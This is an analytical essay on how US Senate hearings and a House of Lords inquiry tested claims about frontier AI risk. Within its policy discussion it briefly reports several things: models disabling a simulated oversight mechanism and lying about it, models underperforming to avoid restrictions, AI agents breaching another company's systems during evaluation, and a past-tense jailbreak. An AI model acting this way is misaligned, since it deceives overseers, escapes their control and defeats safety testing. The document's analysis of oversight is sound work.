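# How Legislative Committees Have Scrutinized Claims About Frontier AI Risk

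## What committees do and how to judge their scrutiny

A legislative committee is a small group of legislators who do work that the full chamber has no time for, such as studying a subject, questioning ministers and outside experts, or going through a draft law line by line. Since 2022, committees in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and the European Union have taken evidence on whether the most capable AI systems could cause mass harm or escape human control. The subject is awkward for them because experts disagree about it and the companies under discussion hold much of the data that might settle the disagreement.

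### How committees differ

British select committees investigate and report, and most have no part in drafting legislation. The House of Commons has one for each government department, with up to 11 members who choose their own line of inquiry. Committees of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, take on broader subjects and have more time for them, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*. Inquiries have no fixed template, but *Select committees*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, gives the usual order. The committee publishes terms of reference and invites written evidence from anyone. It then calls some people in for questioning and publishes a report with recommendations. The government has promised a response to every report within 60 days, though it often takes longer. Chairs usually try to get all members to sign, since a unanimous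 report carries more weight across parties, and this gives them a reason to soften a point that the evidence supports but one party dislikes. Canadian and Australian parliamentary committees work in broadly the same way.

Committees of the US Congress have more power over legislation and less obligation to explain themselves. Their main public activity is the hearing, a session in which members question witnesses. A committee may then "mark up" a bill, which means debating and amending its text before sending it to the full chamber. But the Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) says that no rule requires a bill to rest on testimony, or a committee that has held hearings to produce a bill. Often the only product is the record of the session, which can itself be incomplete. Committees post witnesses' prepared statements soon afterwards, but the U.S. Senate's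 *Frequently Asked Questions about Committees* warns that these often leave out the questions and answers. That exchange, which matters most for judging whether senators tested a claim, is preserved in the webcast.

In the European Parliament, committees start with a draft law proposed by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Parliament has 22 standing committees, each with 25 to 90 members. According to the Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*, the lead committee appoints a rapporteur, who drafts the Parliament's changes and speaks for it on the proposal, and each of the other political groups appoints a "shadow" to press its own amendments. After the full Parliament votes, the rapporteur and committee chair lead negotiations with the Council, where the member states' governments sit. In the 2019–24 term, which produced the EU's AI Act, the two institutions agreed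 on every such law without reaching conciliation, the last formal stage, so most of the bargaining that mattered took place around the committee's amendments.

These differences affect how easily an outsider can check a committee's work. British committees publish their evidence alongside their reports, so a reader can compare the two. In Washington, the reader has to match a senator's questions with a bill that may appear months later and cite no one. In Brussels, committees produce the wording of a law, and the reasons for it are scattered across amendments and negotiations.

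### Frontier AI and the claims people make about it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the agents built on them (programs in which a model plans and carries out tasks with little supervision). The systems this covers change as models improve. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that at the end of 2025 agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. If a committee spends a year on an inquiry, the frontier will have changed by the time it reports.

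A risk claim is a statement to a committee about what AI can do, tends to do, will do by some date, or could be prevented from doing. The examples here are invented but typical.

| Kind of claim | What it asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a model can do | "This model can find exploitable flaws in power-grid software." |
| Behaviour | What a model tends to do | "Models act differently when they detect a test." |
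| Forecast | What will happen, and by when | "AI will do most AI research by 2030." |
| Remedy | What a rule would achieve | "Licensing the largest models would keep dangerous ones off the market." |

A single sentence of testimony can contain all four, such as "Unless we license them, AI agents will within three years be able to copy themselves out of the laboratory, and will try." Each part needs different evidence, so a member who asks only whether the whole sentence is true will not learn much.

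Capability claims are the easiest to test, because someone can give the model the task. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. A committee member can ask which model it was, what tools and help it had, and who scored it. Many benchmarks reward shortcuts. A success shows that a model can do the task under the test conditions, but a failure may show only that these testers did not get it to. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world.

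When a claim concerns a model's behaviour, the issue is how often the behaviour occurs and under what conditions. Researchers have told models to achieve a goal "at all costs" and watched them disable a simulated oversight mechanism, then give false accounts of what they had done. A committee that hears this result needs to know how many runs produced it, how far the instructions pushed the model, and whether anything similar has happened in ordinary use. The best evidence would combine repeated trials in varied settings with records of incidents after release. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be, because models increasingly recognize tests. During evaluations, OpenAI's o3 model produced reasoning text that explicitly raised the possibility that it was being tested.

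Members can check whether a witness's forecast has a date and a measurable threshold, even though nobody can yet check whether it is right. Without both, the forecast can't be proved wrong. Members can also ask what it is based on. One common basis is the length of task that agents can complete on their own, which has doubled about every seven months since 2019. That is a factor of 3.3 a year, in line with the jump from under ten minutes to half an hour. The trend may not last, since Bengio and colleagues regard a plateau, steady progress and sharp acceleration as all plausible up to 2030.

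Testing a claim about a remedy requires evidence of what happened where a similar rule already applies, what it cost, whether companies complied, and how well the safeguard it requires withstands attack. Researchers have bypassed some models' safety training simply by putting a harmful request into the past tense, which is directly relevant to any promise that compulsory safeguards would stop misuse. A witness who is right about a danger may still be wrong about the remedy, because expertise in how models work does not automatically extend to what a licensing office could do about them.

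### Four questions for every committee

One way to judge a committee's scrutiny is to look at who testified and who was missing. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) listed all 21 people who testified at six US Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, and found that they came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Leach is a severe critic of that industry and of the idea of general AI, but her count does not depend on those views. Counting by employer has a weakness, though, because companies hold test results that nobody else has, and a committee that kept them out would know less. The absence of someone who could have contradicted a particular claim, such as a biologist when the subject is bioweapons, is usually more telling.

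One way to judge a committee's scrutiny is to look at which claims its members tested. Testing a claim means asking for the data, a probability, the method behind a result, or a second opinion from someone with no stake in the answer. Hostile questions about a witness's motives do not count, and neither do invitations to repeat a warning at greater length. Many findings in committee reports are claims that members heard but did not question. That may be reasonable when the point is uncontroversial, but it is a failing when a recommendation depends on it.

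A reader should be able to trace each main recommendation to evidence. A committee can hear excellent testimony about capabilities and almost none about a new regulator, yet still recommend creating one. The table of claims helps here because every recommendation contains a remedy claim, and evidence that a danger is real does not support that claim on its own.

Judging a committee's scrutiny in hindsight involves tracking what happened to the claim and to the recommendation separately, because a government may adopt a proposal whose factual basis has proved wrong, or ignore one that later events have supported. Adoption is also weak evidence of influence, since ministers may have been planning the measure anyway. A study by the Institute for Government, based on more than forty interviews, found that the impact of select committees is hard to define and that how scrutiny changes government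 is poorly understood.

Hindsight is the main risk in answering the last question. Suppose one witness puts the chance of some disaster within five years at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If the disaster happens, the first witness will have given it ten times the probability that the second did. If it doesn't, the second will have given that outcome a probability of 99% against the first's 90%, which is very weak evidence in the second's favor. Neither outcome shows whether the committee asked where the 10% came from. A warning can also look foolish later because it led to a rule that prevented the harm. Later events can still help by revealing a question that members could have asked with the information they had at the time.

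### What the evidence supports

Judging whether a committee followed the evidence requires an account of what the evidence was. The broadest available is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second in a series that began after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations. The report covers research published before December 2025 and makes no policy recommendations.

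Some of its findings are firm. General-purpose AI was improving quickly but unevenly. Systems could answer expert-level science questions but still miscounted objects in a picture. Criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks. Several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons. Models were also distinguishing tests from real use, and exploiting loopholes in evaluations, more often than before.

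Bengio and colleagues could not say whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, or how far the practical difficulty of making a weapon still holds people back. They also reported that experts were deeply split on loss of control, which they define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Some experts found human extinction plausible, while others thought the necessary capabilities would never arrive or that monitoring would catch the problem. In Bengio and colleagues' account, loss of control requires systems that are capable of undermining control, have a propensity to do so, and are deployed where they have the access to do harm. They judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities. They call the resulting problem for legislators the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench useless rules and waiting may leave society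 exposed.

No committee sitting in 2023 could have read any of this, so we cannot grade that year's committees by whether they reached the same conclusions. But a question that more than 100 experts still considered open at the end of 2025 was almost certainly open in 2023, and a committee that treated it as settled, in either direction, went further than the evidence allowed.

In July 2026 the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, warned that safeguards could not keep pace with capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, reported that new models had raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, and that behaviour that undermines control had become a major practical obstacle to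 safety testing. In September the UN panel assessed a breach that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio, who also co-chairs the panel, said all three conditions had come together in a real system.

This does not make the February judgement careless, because it described the systems of 2025 and reserved "loss of control" for cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The panel's looser definition requires only that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, and the panel does not predict a severe case. But any committee that relied on the February text in late 2026 was using an old assessment.

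### How 272 experts ranked the risks

The other yardstick is expert opinion, measured by a Delphi study. Such a study asks a panel the same questions several times, showing members each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds so that they can revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 finished. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and experts rated severity only for the kinds they knew about. They did so by spreading 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They rated each risk twice, once assuming no new AI-specific measures ("business as usual") and once assuming sensible, cost-effective ones ("pragmatic mitigations").

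| Risk | Mean severity (1–5), business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

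The order of the top five risks means little, because only 0.05 of a point separates first from fifth. The experts' probability estimates are more informative. Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030, and with mitigations they put no risk below 5%. A committee that passed over weapons, cyberattacks, racing between developers or the concentration of power left out a risk that the experts rank near the top.

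The study is weak support for a remedy. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work, and they deliberately left "pragmatic mitigations" vague, so different experts may have pictured different policies. The researchers also caution that the percentages summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Some participants volunteered for the survey, and volunteers may worry more about AI risk than their colleagues do.

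The word "catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to something like democracy, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. A witness who tells a committee that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in five is citing a real estimate, but the member should then ask what counted as a catastrophe. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but at least one of them set the threshold at around 800 million deaths.

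## The US Senate "Oversight of AI" hearings, 2023–24

Between May 2023 and September 2024, the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held six hearings under the title "Oversight of AI". Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Both had been state attorneys general, and they repeatedly asked about lawsuits, recalls and enforcement. The subcommittee issued no report, so the best evidence of how its members judged the testimony is their questions and the bills they wrote.

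| Date | Subject | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| May 16, 2023 | Rules for AI | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Gary Marcus (New York University) |
| July 25, 2023 | Principles for regulation | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal), Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley) |
| September 12, 2023 | Legislating on AI | William Dally (Nvidia), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) |
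| January 2024 | The future of journalism | Danielle Coffey (News Media Alliance), Jeff Jarvis (City University of New York), Curtis LeGeyt (National Association of Broadcasters), Roger Lynch (Condé Nast) |
| April 2024 | Election deepfakes | David Scanlan (New Hampshire secretary of state), Zohaib Ahmed (Resemble AI), Ben Colman (Reality Defender), Rijul Gupta (Deep Media) |
| September 17, 2024 | Insiders' perspectives | Helen Toner (formerly on OpenAI's board), William Saunders (formerly OpenAI), Margaret Mitchell (formerly Google), David Evan Harris (formerly Meta) |

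The hearings of May 2023, July 2023 and September 2024 dealt most directly with frontier AI. Ten people testified at them, all under oath. None was a biologist, and none worked for a licensing agency. The only government witness in the series was Scanlan, who testified about deepfakes.

### Altman's request for a license

At the May hearing, Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress to consider regulating his own industry by licensing and testing AI models "above a threshold of capabilities". When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, demanded specifics, Altman proposed an agency that could grant and withdraw licenses, a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and audits by outside experts. One of the tests would check whether a model could copy itself and escape.

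The senators learned much less about the danger behind the proposal. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records Blumenthal reading out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, which were Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare, and Altman talked about jobs. Another witness, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the industry's methods, pointed out that Altman had never told the senators his worst fear. Altman then said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" in many ways. Blumenthal thanked him and gave Hawley the floor, and the exchange ended without a question about how AI might cause human extinction or how likely that was.

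Senators pressed harder on how to regulate AI. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power plants, which require a license to build, and Altman agreed that AI tools should require one too. Marcus had already called for a cabinet-level organization. Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, was the only witness who argued against a new agency. She wanted rules for particular high-risk uses of AI and said that existing regulators could start enforcing them at once, while a new agency might delay action on harms that were already happening. Graham told her he couldn't understand how anyone could oppose an agency for such a transformative technology, but he interrupted most of her attempts to explain. Christopher Coons, a Delaware Democrat, answered her argument better, saying that existing regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they would need.

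Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, asked which systems a licensing law would cover. Altman said a compute threshold would be the easiest to write, but Congress would have to keep changing it as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, and when Ossoff pushed him for examples, he named changing people's beliefs and helping to create new biological agents. Developers can count training operations in advance, but the count is only a rough guide to danger. A capability threshold would target the danger more directly, but it would require reliable tests, and Amodei told the same subcommittee ten weeks later that the science of testing was "in its infancy".

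Altman also said that he wanted licensing for future AI systems, not the models of 2023. When Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, said that she could not imagine a scheme broad enough for everything AI can do, he replied that he had in mind systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a person. He added that such systems might take a long time to arrive. The case for his main recommendation therefore depended on a forecast, which the senators would have needed to examine.

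### Amodei's biological weapons forecast

In July, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, another AI developer, gave senators a forecast with dates. He said his company had spent six months studying the misuse of biology with biosecurity specialists. Making a biological weapon involves some steps that a person cannot learn from Google or a textbook, and he said current AI tools could fill in some of them, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from those tools, he saw "a substantial risk" that within two to three years AI could supply all the missing pieces, enabling many more people to carry out large-scale attacks. Near the end of the hearing he told senators to focus on 2025 and 2026, with "some chance of 2024".

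Amodei's warning combined a test result, an extrapolation and an assumption about what holds attackers back. To assess the test result, senators needed to know how much the models helped someone who already had a search engine, how often they were wrong, and whether a beginner would have noticed the errors. They also needed to know exactly what Amodei was extrapolating and whether the trend had been steady. The assumption needed scrutiny too, because a model that supplies missing knowledge may still leave its user without the equipment or practical skill.

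The first question after the opening statements was about the 2024 election. Hawley then asked how much of Anthropic Google owned, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked about fake political videos, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked about privacy and songwriters' rights. In Hendrix's *Transcript* of the July hearing (2023), biology came up again in the second round, when Blumenthal asked whether countermeasures were within reach. He later came close to asking about method when he contrasted Anthropic's specialists with an unnamed company that, as he recalled, had used graduate students for the same work. He asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers, and Amodei agreed. Blumenthal's question was sensible as one about future rules, but he took Anthropic's own result for granted.

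Some of the details would have been unwise to discuss in public, but the subcommittee could have asked for a closed briefing or a second opinion. A second opinion may have been easy to find, because Amodei said he had briefed several government officials and all of them "found the results disquieting". None of those officials testified. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a press release Senator Hawley's office issued the next day, summarized his questions as concerning Big Tech's role in smaller AI companies, supply chains and the offshoring of jobs. Those were legitimate subjects, and Amodei himself had listed the supply chain as his first recommendation. But the subcommittee hardly examined the day's most specific claim about mass harm.

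Amodei's forecast has held up fairly well. The period he named ran from July 2025 to July 2026, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons. In September 2024, Saunders testified that OpenAI's newest system could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. Helping experts with a known threat is less dangerous than helping novices, so the three accounts are consistent with a risk that has grown steadily since 2023.

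That does not settle the forecast's claim that many more people could carry out large attacks. A developer that cannot rule out a capability has not shown that it exists, and the practical difficulty of making a weapon may still hold people back. The absence of an attack does not refute the forecast either, because Amodei predicted only "a substantial risk".

In July, senators let another number pass without question. Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, said that by his calculations the right regulation might cut the chance of a "rogue AI" by a factor of a hundred. Blumenthal thanked him and turned to Russell. Nobody asked for the calculation, the starting figure, or which rules would account for most of the reduction. The starting figure matters because a hundredfold cut could take the risk from 10% to 0.1%, or from 1% to 0.01%, and the case for an expensive agency is quite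 different in each.

Amodei told the subcommittee that every new model should have to pass a series of safety tests before release, including tests by outsiders and government experts. But he also said that developers could not easily detect all of a system's capabilities without first releasing it widely, and he warned that without better measurement, regulation would become "a rubber stamp". He therefore recommended funding research on testing, particularly at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that sets measurement standards. He also wanted a way to recall models that passed a test and later proved unsafe.

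### Saunders and the date of human-level AI

By September 2024 the senators had heard from several company leaders, and Hawley said that they would now begin to test those leaders' promises by hearing from people who had left the companies. He read Toner a passage from Altman's May 2023 testimony, which said that OpenAI tested its systems extensively and brought in outside experts before each release, and asked her whether it was accurate. In Hendrix's *Transcript* of the September hearing (2024), Toner answers that one could accurately describe the company's work that way, but that the real issue was how much testing was enough and who decided. She had already given Blumenthal the example of Microsoft releasing GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board that the two companies had set up for such decisions.

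This was the best check in the series, because a senator took one witness's sworn claim to another who was in a position to know. But Toner was not neutral, since she had accused Altman of giving OpenAI's board inaccurate information about safety, and no one from the company was there to respond. OpenAI's absence also affected Saunders's most alarming claim about the present. He testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other employees could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models. No senator asked whether OpenAI had since fixed this, and no one on the panel could have answered.

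Saunders, who had worked for three years on techniques for controlling AI, also said it was plausible that someone could build AGI "in as little as three years". He used OpenAI's definition of AGI, an autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. His main evidence was a new OpenAI model that had won a gold medal in a computer science competition its predecessor could not qualify for. He acknowledged that significant gaps remained. But a programming contest covers only a small part of the work people are paid to do, and no senator asked him why the result supported his timeline.

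Blumenthal had mentioned a prediction of one to three years in his opening statement, but he asked the witnesses for a date only at the end, when he invited anyone to predict the arrival of AI "as smart as people". Saunders put the odds of "something that could be catastrophically dangerous" arriving in roughly three years at 10% or more, though he thought the wait would probably be longer. The 10% was not his probability of AGI, because a system could be catastrophically dangerous without being able to do most jobs. Across the hearings, the witnesses' forecasts differed as much in what they were predicting as in when they expected it.

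| Witness | Date | Event | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | May 2023 | AGI | Perhaps 50 years |
| Amodei | July 2023 | AI supplies all the missing steps in biological weapons work | "Substantial risk" in 2–3 years |
| Amodei | July 2023 | Truly autonomous models | More than 2–3 years, perhaps not much more |
| Bengio | July 2023 | Human-level intelligence | A few years to decades |
| Toner, reporting views inside AI companies | September 2024 | AGI | 10–20 years for many people, 1–3 for some |
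| Saunders | September 2024 | AGI | Plausible in as little as 3 years |
| Saunders | September 2024 | Something potentially catastrophic | At least a 10% chance in about 3 years |

Saunders's three years run until September 2027, so his forecast is still open. Agents have improved quickly since he testified, and his former employer was testing the agents behind the 2026 Hugging Face breach. Both developments make his concern look more reasonable than it may have looked in 2024, but neither shows that a system can outperform people at most paid work. Because he said the wait would probably be longer than three years, the absence of such a system by September 2027 would be very weak evidence against his view.

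Mitchell, a computer scientist who specializes in evaluating AI systems, challenged the question. She said she didn't know what it would mean for an AI system to have human-level intelligence, and that researchers would do better to ask which tasks a system can perform. Starting there would have been useful because every forecaster would have had to name something measurable, but she spoke last, and the hearing ended a few minutes later. By then Blumenthal had little interest in dates, and said he wouldn't believe anyone who told him not to worry for five or ten years.

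### Leach's analysis of the six hearings

Leach went through about 15 hours of recorded testimony looking for assumptions that the witnesses and senators shared. She marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them by theme and wrote notes on each, drawing on political theorists who study how powerful groups shape what other people believe to be in their own interests. She repeatedly found the assumptions that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies must stay ahead of foreign rivals. Her quotations show that each assumption was present, but she does not count how often it occurs, so her analysis does not establish how much of the testimony these ideas took up.

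Leach's count of witnesses needs correcting. She writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but her appendix lists 21 participants. It places eight in the technology industry alone, three in industry and another field (Marcus, Bengio and Mitchell), and two formerly in industry (Toner and Saunders). The industry's share is therefore 38% counting only the first group, 52% with the mixed cases, and 62% with those formerly in industry. It rises to 67% with Harris, who spent five years at Facebook and Meta but whom the appendix lists under academia and civil society. Leach's description of the witnesses as overwhelmingly from industry fits only the wider counts, which include people who came to criticize the companies they had left.

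Leach argues that senators dropped the qualifications from what witnesses had told them about AI's benefits. In May, Altman said he hoped that AI would one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". Leach contrasts this with Blumenthal's remark in July that there are "enormously productive uses", such as curing cancer. She does not quote his next sentence, which weakens the example because in it he called the uses "potentially productive". Her other example, Dick Durbin of Illinois, also spoke of AI's "potential" and of what companies "could" do with it.

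Senators were less careful with warnings. Blumenthal told the July panel that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away" and that he thought all the witnesses agreed, but Bengio had said in his opening statement that human-level AI might take anything from a few years to decades, and he now repeated that it could be "a couple of decades". In his own opening remarks, Blumenthal had already shortened Amodei's estimate of two to three years for biological risks to two years, adding that it "may be shorter". A senator trying to persuade colleagues to act has an obvious reason to choose the earliest date, but a law written for risks expected within two years may be a poor fit if they are twenty years away.

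On inevitability, Leach quotes Dally of Nvidia, who said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Blumenthal, who told the July hearing that a pause in AI development was not going to happen. She concludes that neither Blumenthal nor Altman would consider regulation to slow development or limit the companies' power. This is an overstatement, because both supported a licensing agency, and Altman had said that it should be able to take away a company's license, which would greatly limit that company. Her claim that a pause, which Bengio and Russell had publicly supported that spring, got no serious discussion is better supported.

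Competition with China came up often. Coons worried about Chinese AI that promotes the values of the Communist Party, and Hawley wanted the United States to separate its supply chains from China's. But Russell, who had visited Chinese AI institutions a month earlier, thought that Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat. Toner said in 2024 that people used China as "an all-purpose excuse to not regulate", a point Hawley had asked her to expand on. At least one senator who accepted the rivalry did not see it as a reason to do nothing.

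Leach's argument assumes that the promised benefits are unproven hype. She endorses the linguist Emily Bender's view that the technology will never do what its promoters claim, and she describes AI models as machines that copy patterns without learning anything. Her criticism of the testimony is often fair. Russell valued success in building AGI at $14 quadrillion or more, and no senator asked how he had arrived at the figure. But the prediction has held up badly, given the progress in programming and in finding software flaws that Bengio and colleagues and the Singapore Consensus reported in 2026. A program that finds an unreported flaw is doing more than copying. Cures for cancer and solutions to climate change are still promises, but Leach's question about who will receive the benefits would apply even if they were real.

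### What became of the licensing proposal

The quickest legislative result of the hearings had little to do with catastrophe. In May, Graham asked Altman whether OpenAI claimed protection under Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Altman said that Section 230 was not the right framework for AI. Blumenthal and Hawley then introduced a short bill to deny AI companies that protection, and Blumenthal told the July hearing that they had done so based on the testimony.

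A licensing proposal came later, in early September 2023, when Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for AI legislation. According to CSET, the Georgetown University research center where Toner works, the framework had five parts: an independent oversight body that would license AI developers, legal liability for harm, national security and international competition, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children. Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) adds that companies building sophisticated models, or models for high-risk uses, would have to register with the new body, and that private citizens could sue.

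The framework clearly draws on Altman's proposal, although he was not its only source. Marcus had called for safety reviews before release, and Bengio and Russell had both supported licensing and a national agency in July. Amodei did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one did the testing, so long as it happened fast. The framework went further than Altman by letting citizens sue, which Blumenthal had justified in July by saying that agencies often fall under the influence of the industries they regulate. The senators had heard plenty of support for licensing and some discussion of its weaknesses, but very little about whether it works. Witnesses compared AI with drugs, aircraft and nuclear power, but no one who had run a licensing system for any of those testified about what it cost, what it missed, or how it could keep up with a product that changes every few months.

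The sponsors announced their framework a few days before the hearing on how to legislate, so those at the hearing could only comment on it. Some of the series' most useful exchanges about a remedy came a year later, in September 2024, after the sponsors had decided on their plan. Kennedy was still asking, "What good is licensing going to do?" Harris, an adviser on technology policy, compared it to the licensing of doctors and lawyers, who can lose the right to practice. Kennedy then asked why people harmed by AI could not simply sue under existing law. Toner replied that nobody knew how courts would divide responsibility among the companies involved, and that liability for faulty software was not an encouraging precedent.

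The Senate's leaders were meanwhile gathering advice in private. Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, noted that the September 2023 hearing took place a day before the first of nine AI Insight Forums that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held that autumn. Altman attended the opening session, as did Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, and representatives of labor and civil rights groups. Participants' written statements became public, but there is no transcript of the discussions, so outsiders cannot see which claims anyone challenged. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a policy roadmap. They called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on nondefense AI research, left most of the lawmaking to the committees, and did not propose a licensing agency.

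The forums therefore heard from a wider range of people than the subcommittee did and produced a longer document, but the hearings left far better evidence of how senators reasoned. Neither the forums nor the hearings led Congress to license frontier AI. In September 2023, Blumenthal hoped for a detailed proposal by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). At the last hearing, twelve months later, he was still promising the text "very, very shortly".

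A year later, on September 29, 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would have the Department of Energy, rather than an independent licensing body, set up a program to test advanced AI systems. The bill identifies these systems by the computing power used to train them, the easier of the two options that Altman had given Ossoff. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) explained that developers could not put a system on the market until it met the program's safety criteria. The test would in effect be a license. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks the bill, the department would have 90 days to start the program, and companies that failed to comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

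At the hearings, Montgomery had argued against waiting for a new agency. The bill avoids that wait by using the Department of Energy, which runs national laboratories with long experience of nuclear weapons. But other witnesses had wanted to build up NIST. Amodei recommended funding it in 2023, and in 2024 Harris asked the senators for much more money for its AI Safety Institute. The bill also does not resolve Amodei's worry about measurement, since a ban on untested models protects the public only if the tests detect what is dangerous. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reported that the program would also collect data on the likelihood of harmful AI incidents, which would help with measurement over time.

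The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee, which had held none of these hearings, and LegisLetter lists no further action. Hawley returned to the subject in September 2026, when he chaired a hearing on AI agents that had escaped their developers' control.

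## The House of Lords inquiry into large language models, 2023–24

*Large language models and generative AI*, a report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, gives likelihoods for AI disasters over the three years and the ten years after its publication. The committee prepared these forecasts while US senators were collecting forecasts from their witnesses. It published the report on February 2, 2024, so the three-year window closes in early February 2027, and most of the results are already known.

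The inquiry began on July 7, 2023, according to its official UK Parliament page, *Large language models*. Thirteen peers took part, and Baroness Stowell, a Conservative, chaired the inquiry. They wanted to know how large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would develop over the next three years. They questioned 41 witnesses between September and November, and they received more than 900 pages of written evidence. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, was their specialist adviser.

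The Lords committee's witness list was much more varied than the Senate's. It included staff from Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, four regulators, publishers, lawyers, the government's chief scientific adviser and a minister. But OpenAI sent only written evidence, Anthropic does not appear at all, and nobody who testified was a specialist in biological weapons. The peers also had to cover copyright, competition, jobs and computing power. One panel of four, on September 19, 2023, dealt mainly with risk.

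### A scale for disasters

The committee rated how severe an event would be on a scale from the National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious threats to the country.

| Level | Economic cost | Deaths | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Millions of pounds | 1–8 | 1–17 |
| Limited | Tens of millions | 9–40 | 18–80 |
| Moderate | Hundreds of millions | 41–200 | 81–400 |
| Significant | Billions | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 |
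| Catastrophic | Tens of billions | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 |

A scale like this lets readers check whether a forecast of "catastrophe" has come true. The Lords' threshold is also far lower than the one in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. An event with about 1,000 deaths could count for the Lords, while the experts in the study were considering more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

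The committee was careless, though, about how deaths, casualties and damage combine to make a catastrophe. Its discussion defines one as more than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties "and/or" damage above £10 billion, but its conclusion refers to thousands of UK deaths *and* tens of billions in damage. A cyberattack that cost £20 billion and killed nobody would be a catastrophe under the first wording but not the second.

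### Near-term harms: "minor to moderate"

The risk chapter starts with the dangers the committee thought most immediate: cyberattacks, terrorism, synthetic images of child sexual abuse, and disinformation. The committee concluded that over the next three years LLMs would mostly make existing crimes easier and cheaper, with effects "ranging from minor to moderate". On the report's scale, such effects would mean at most 200 deaths or hundreds of millions of pounds in losses.

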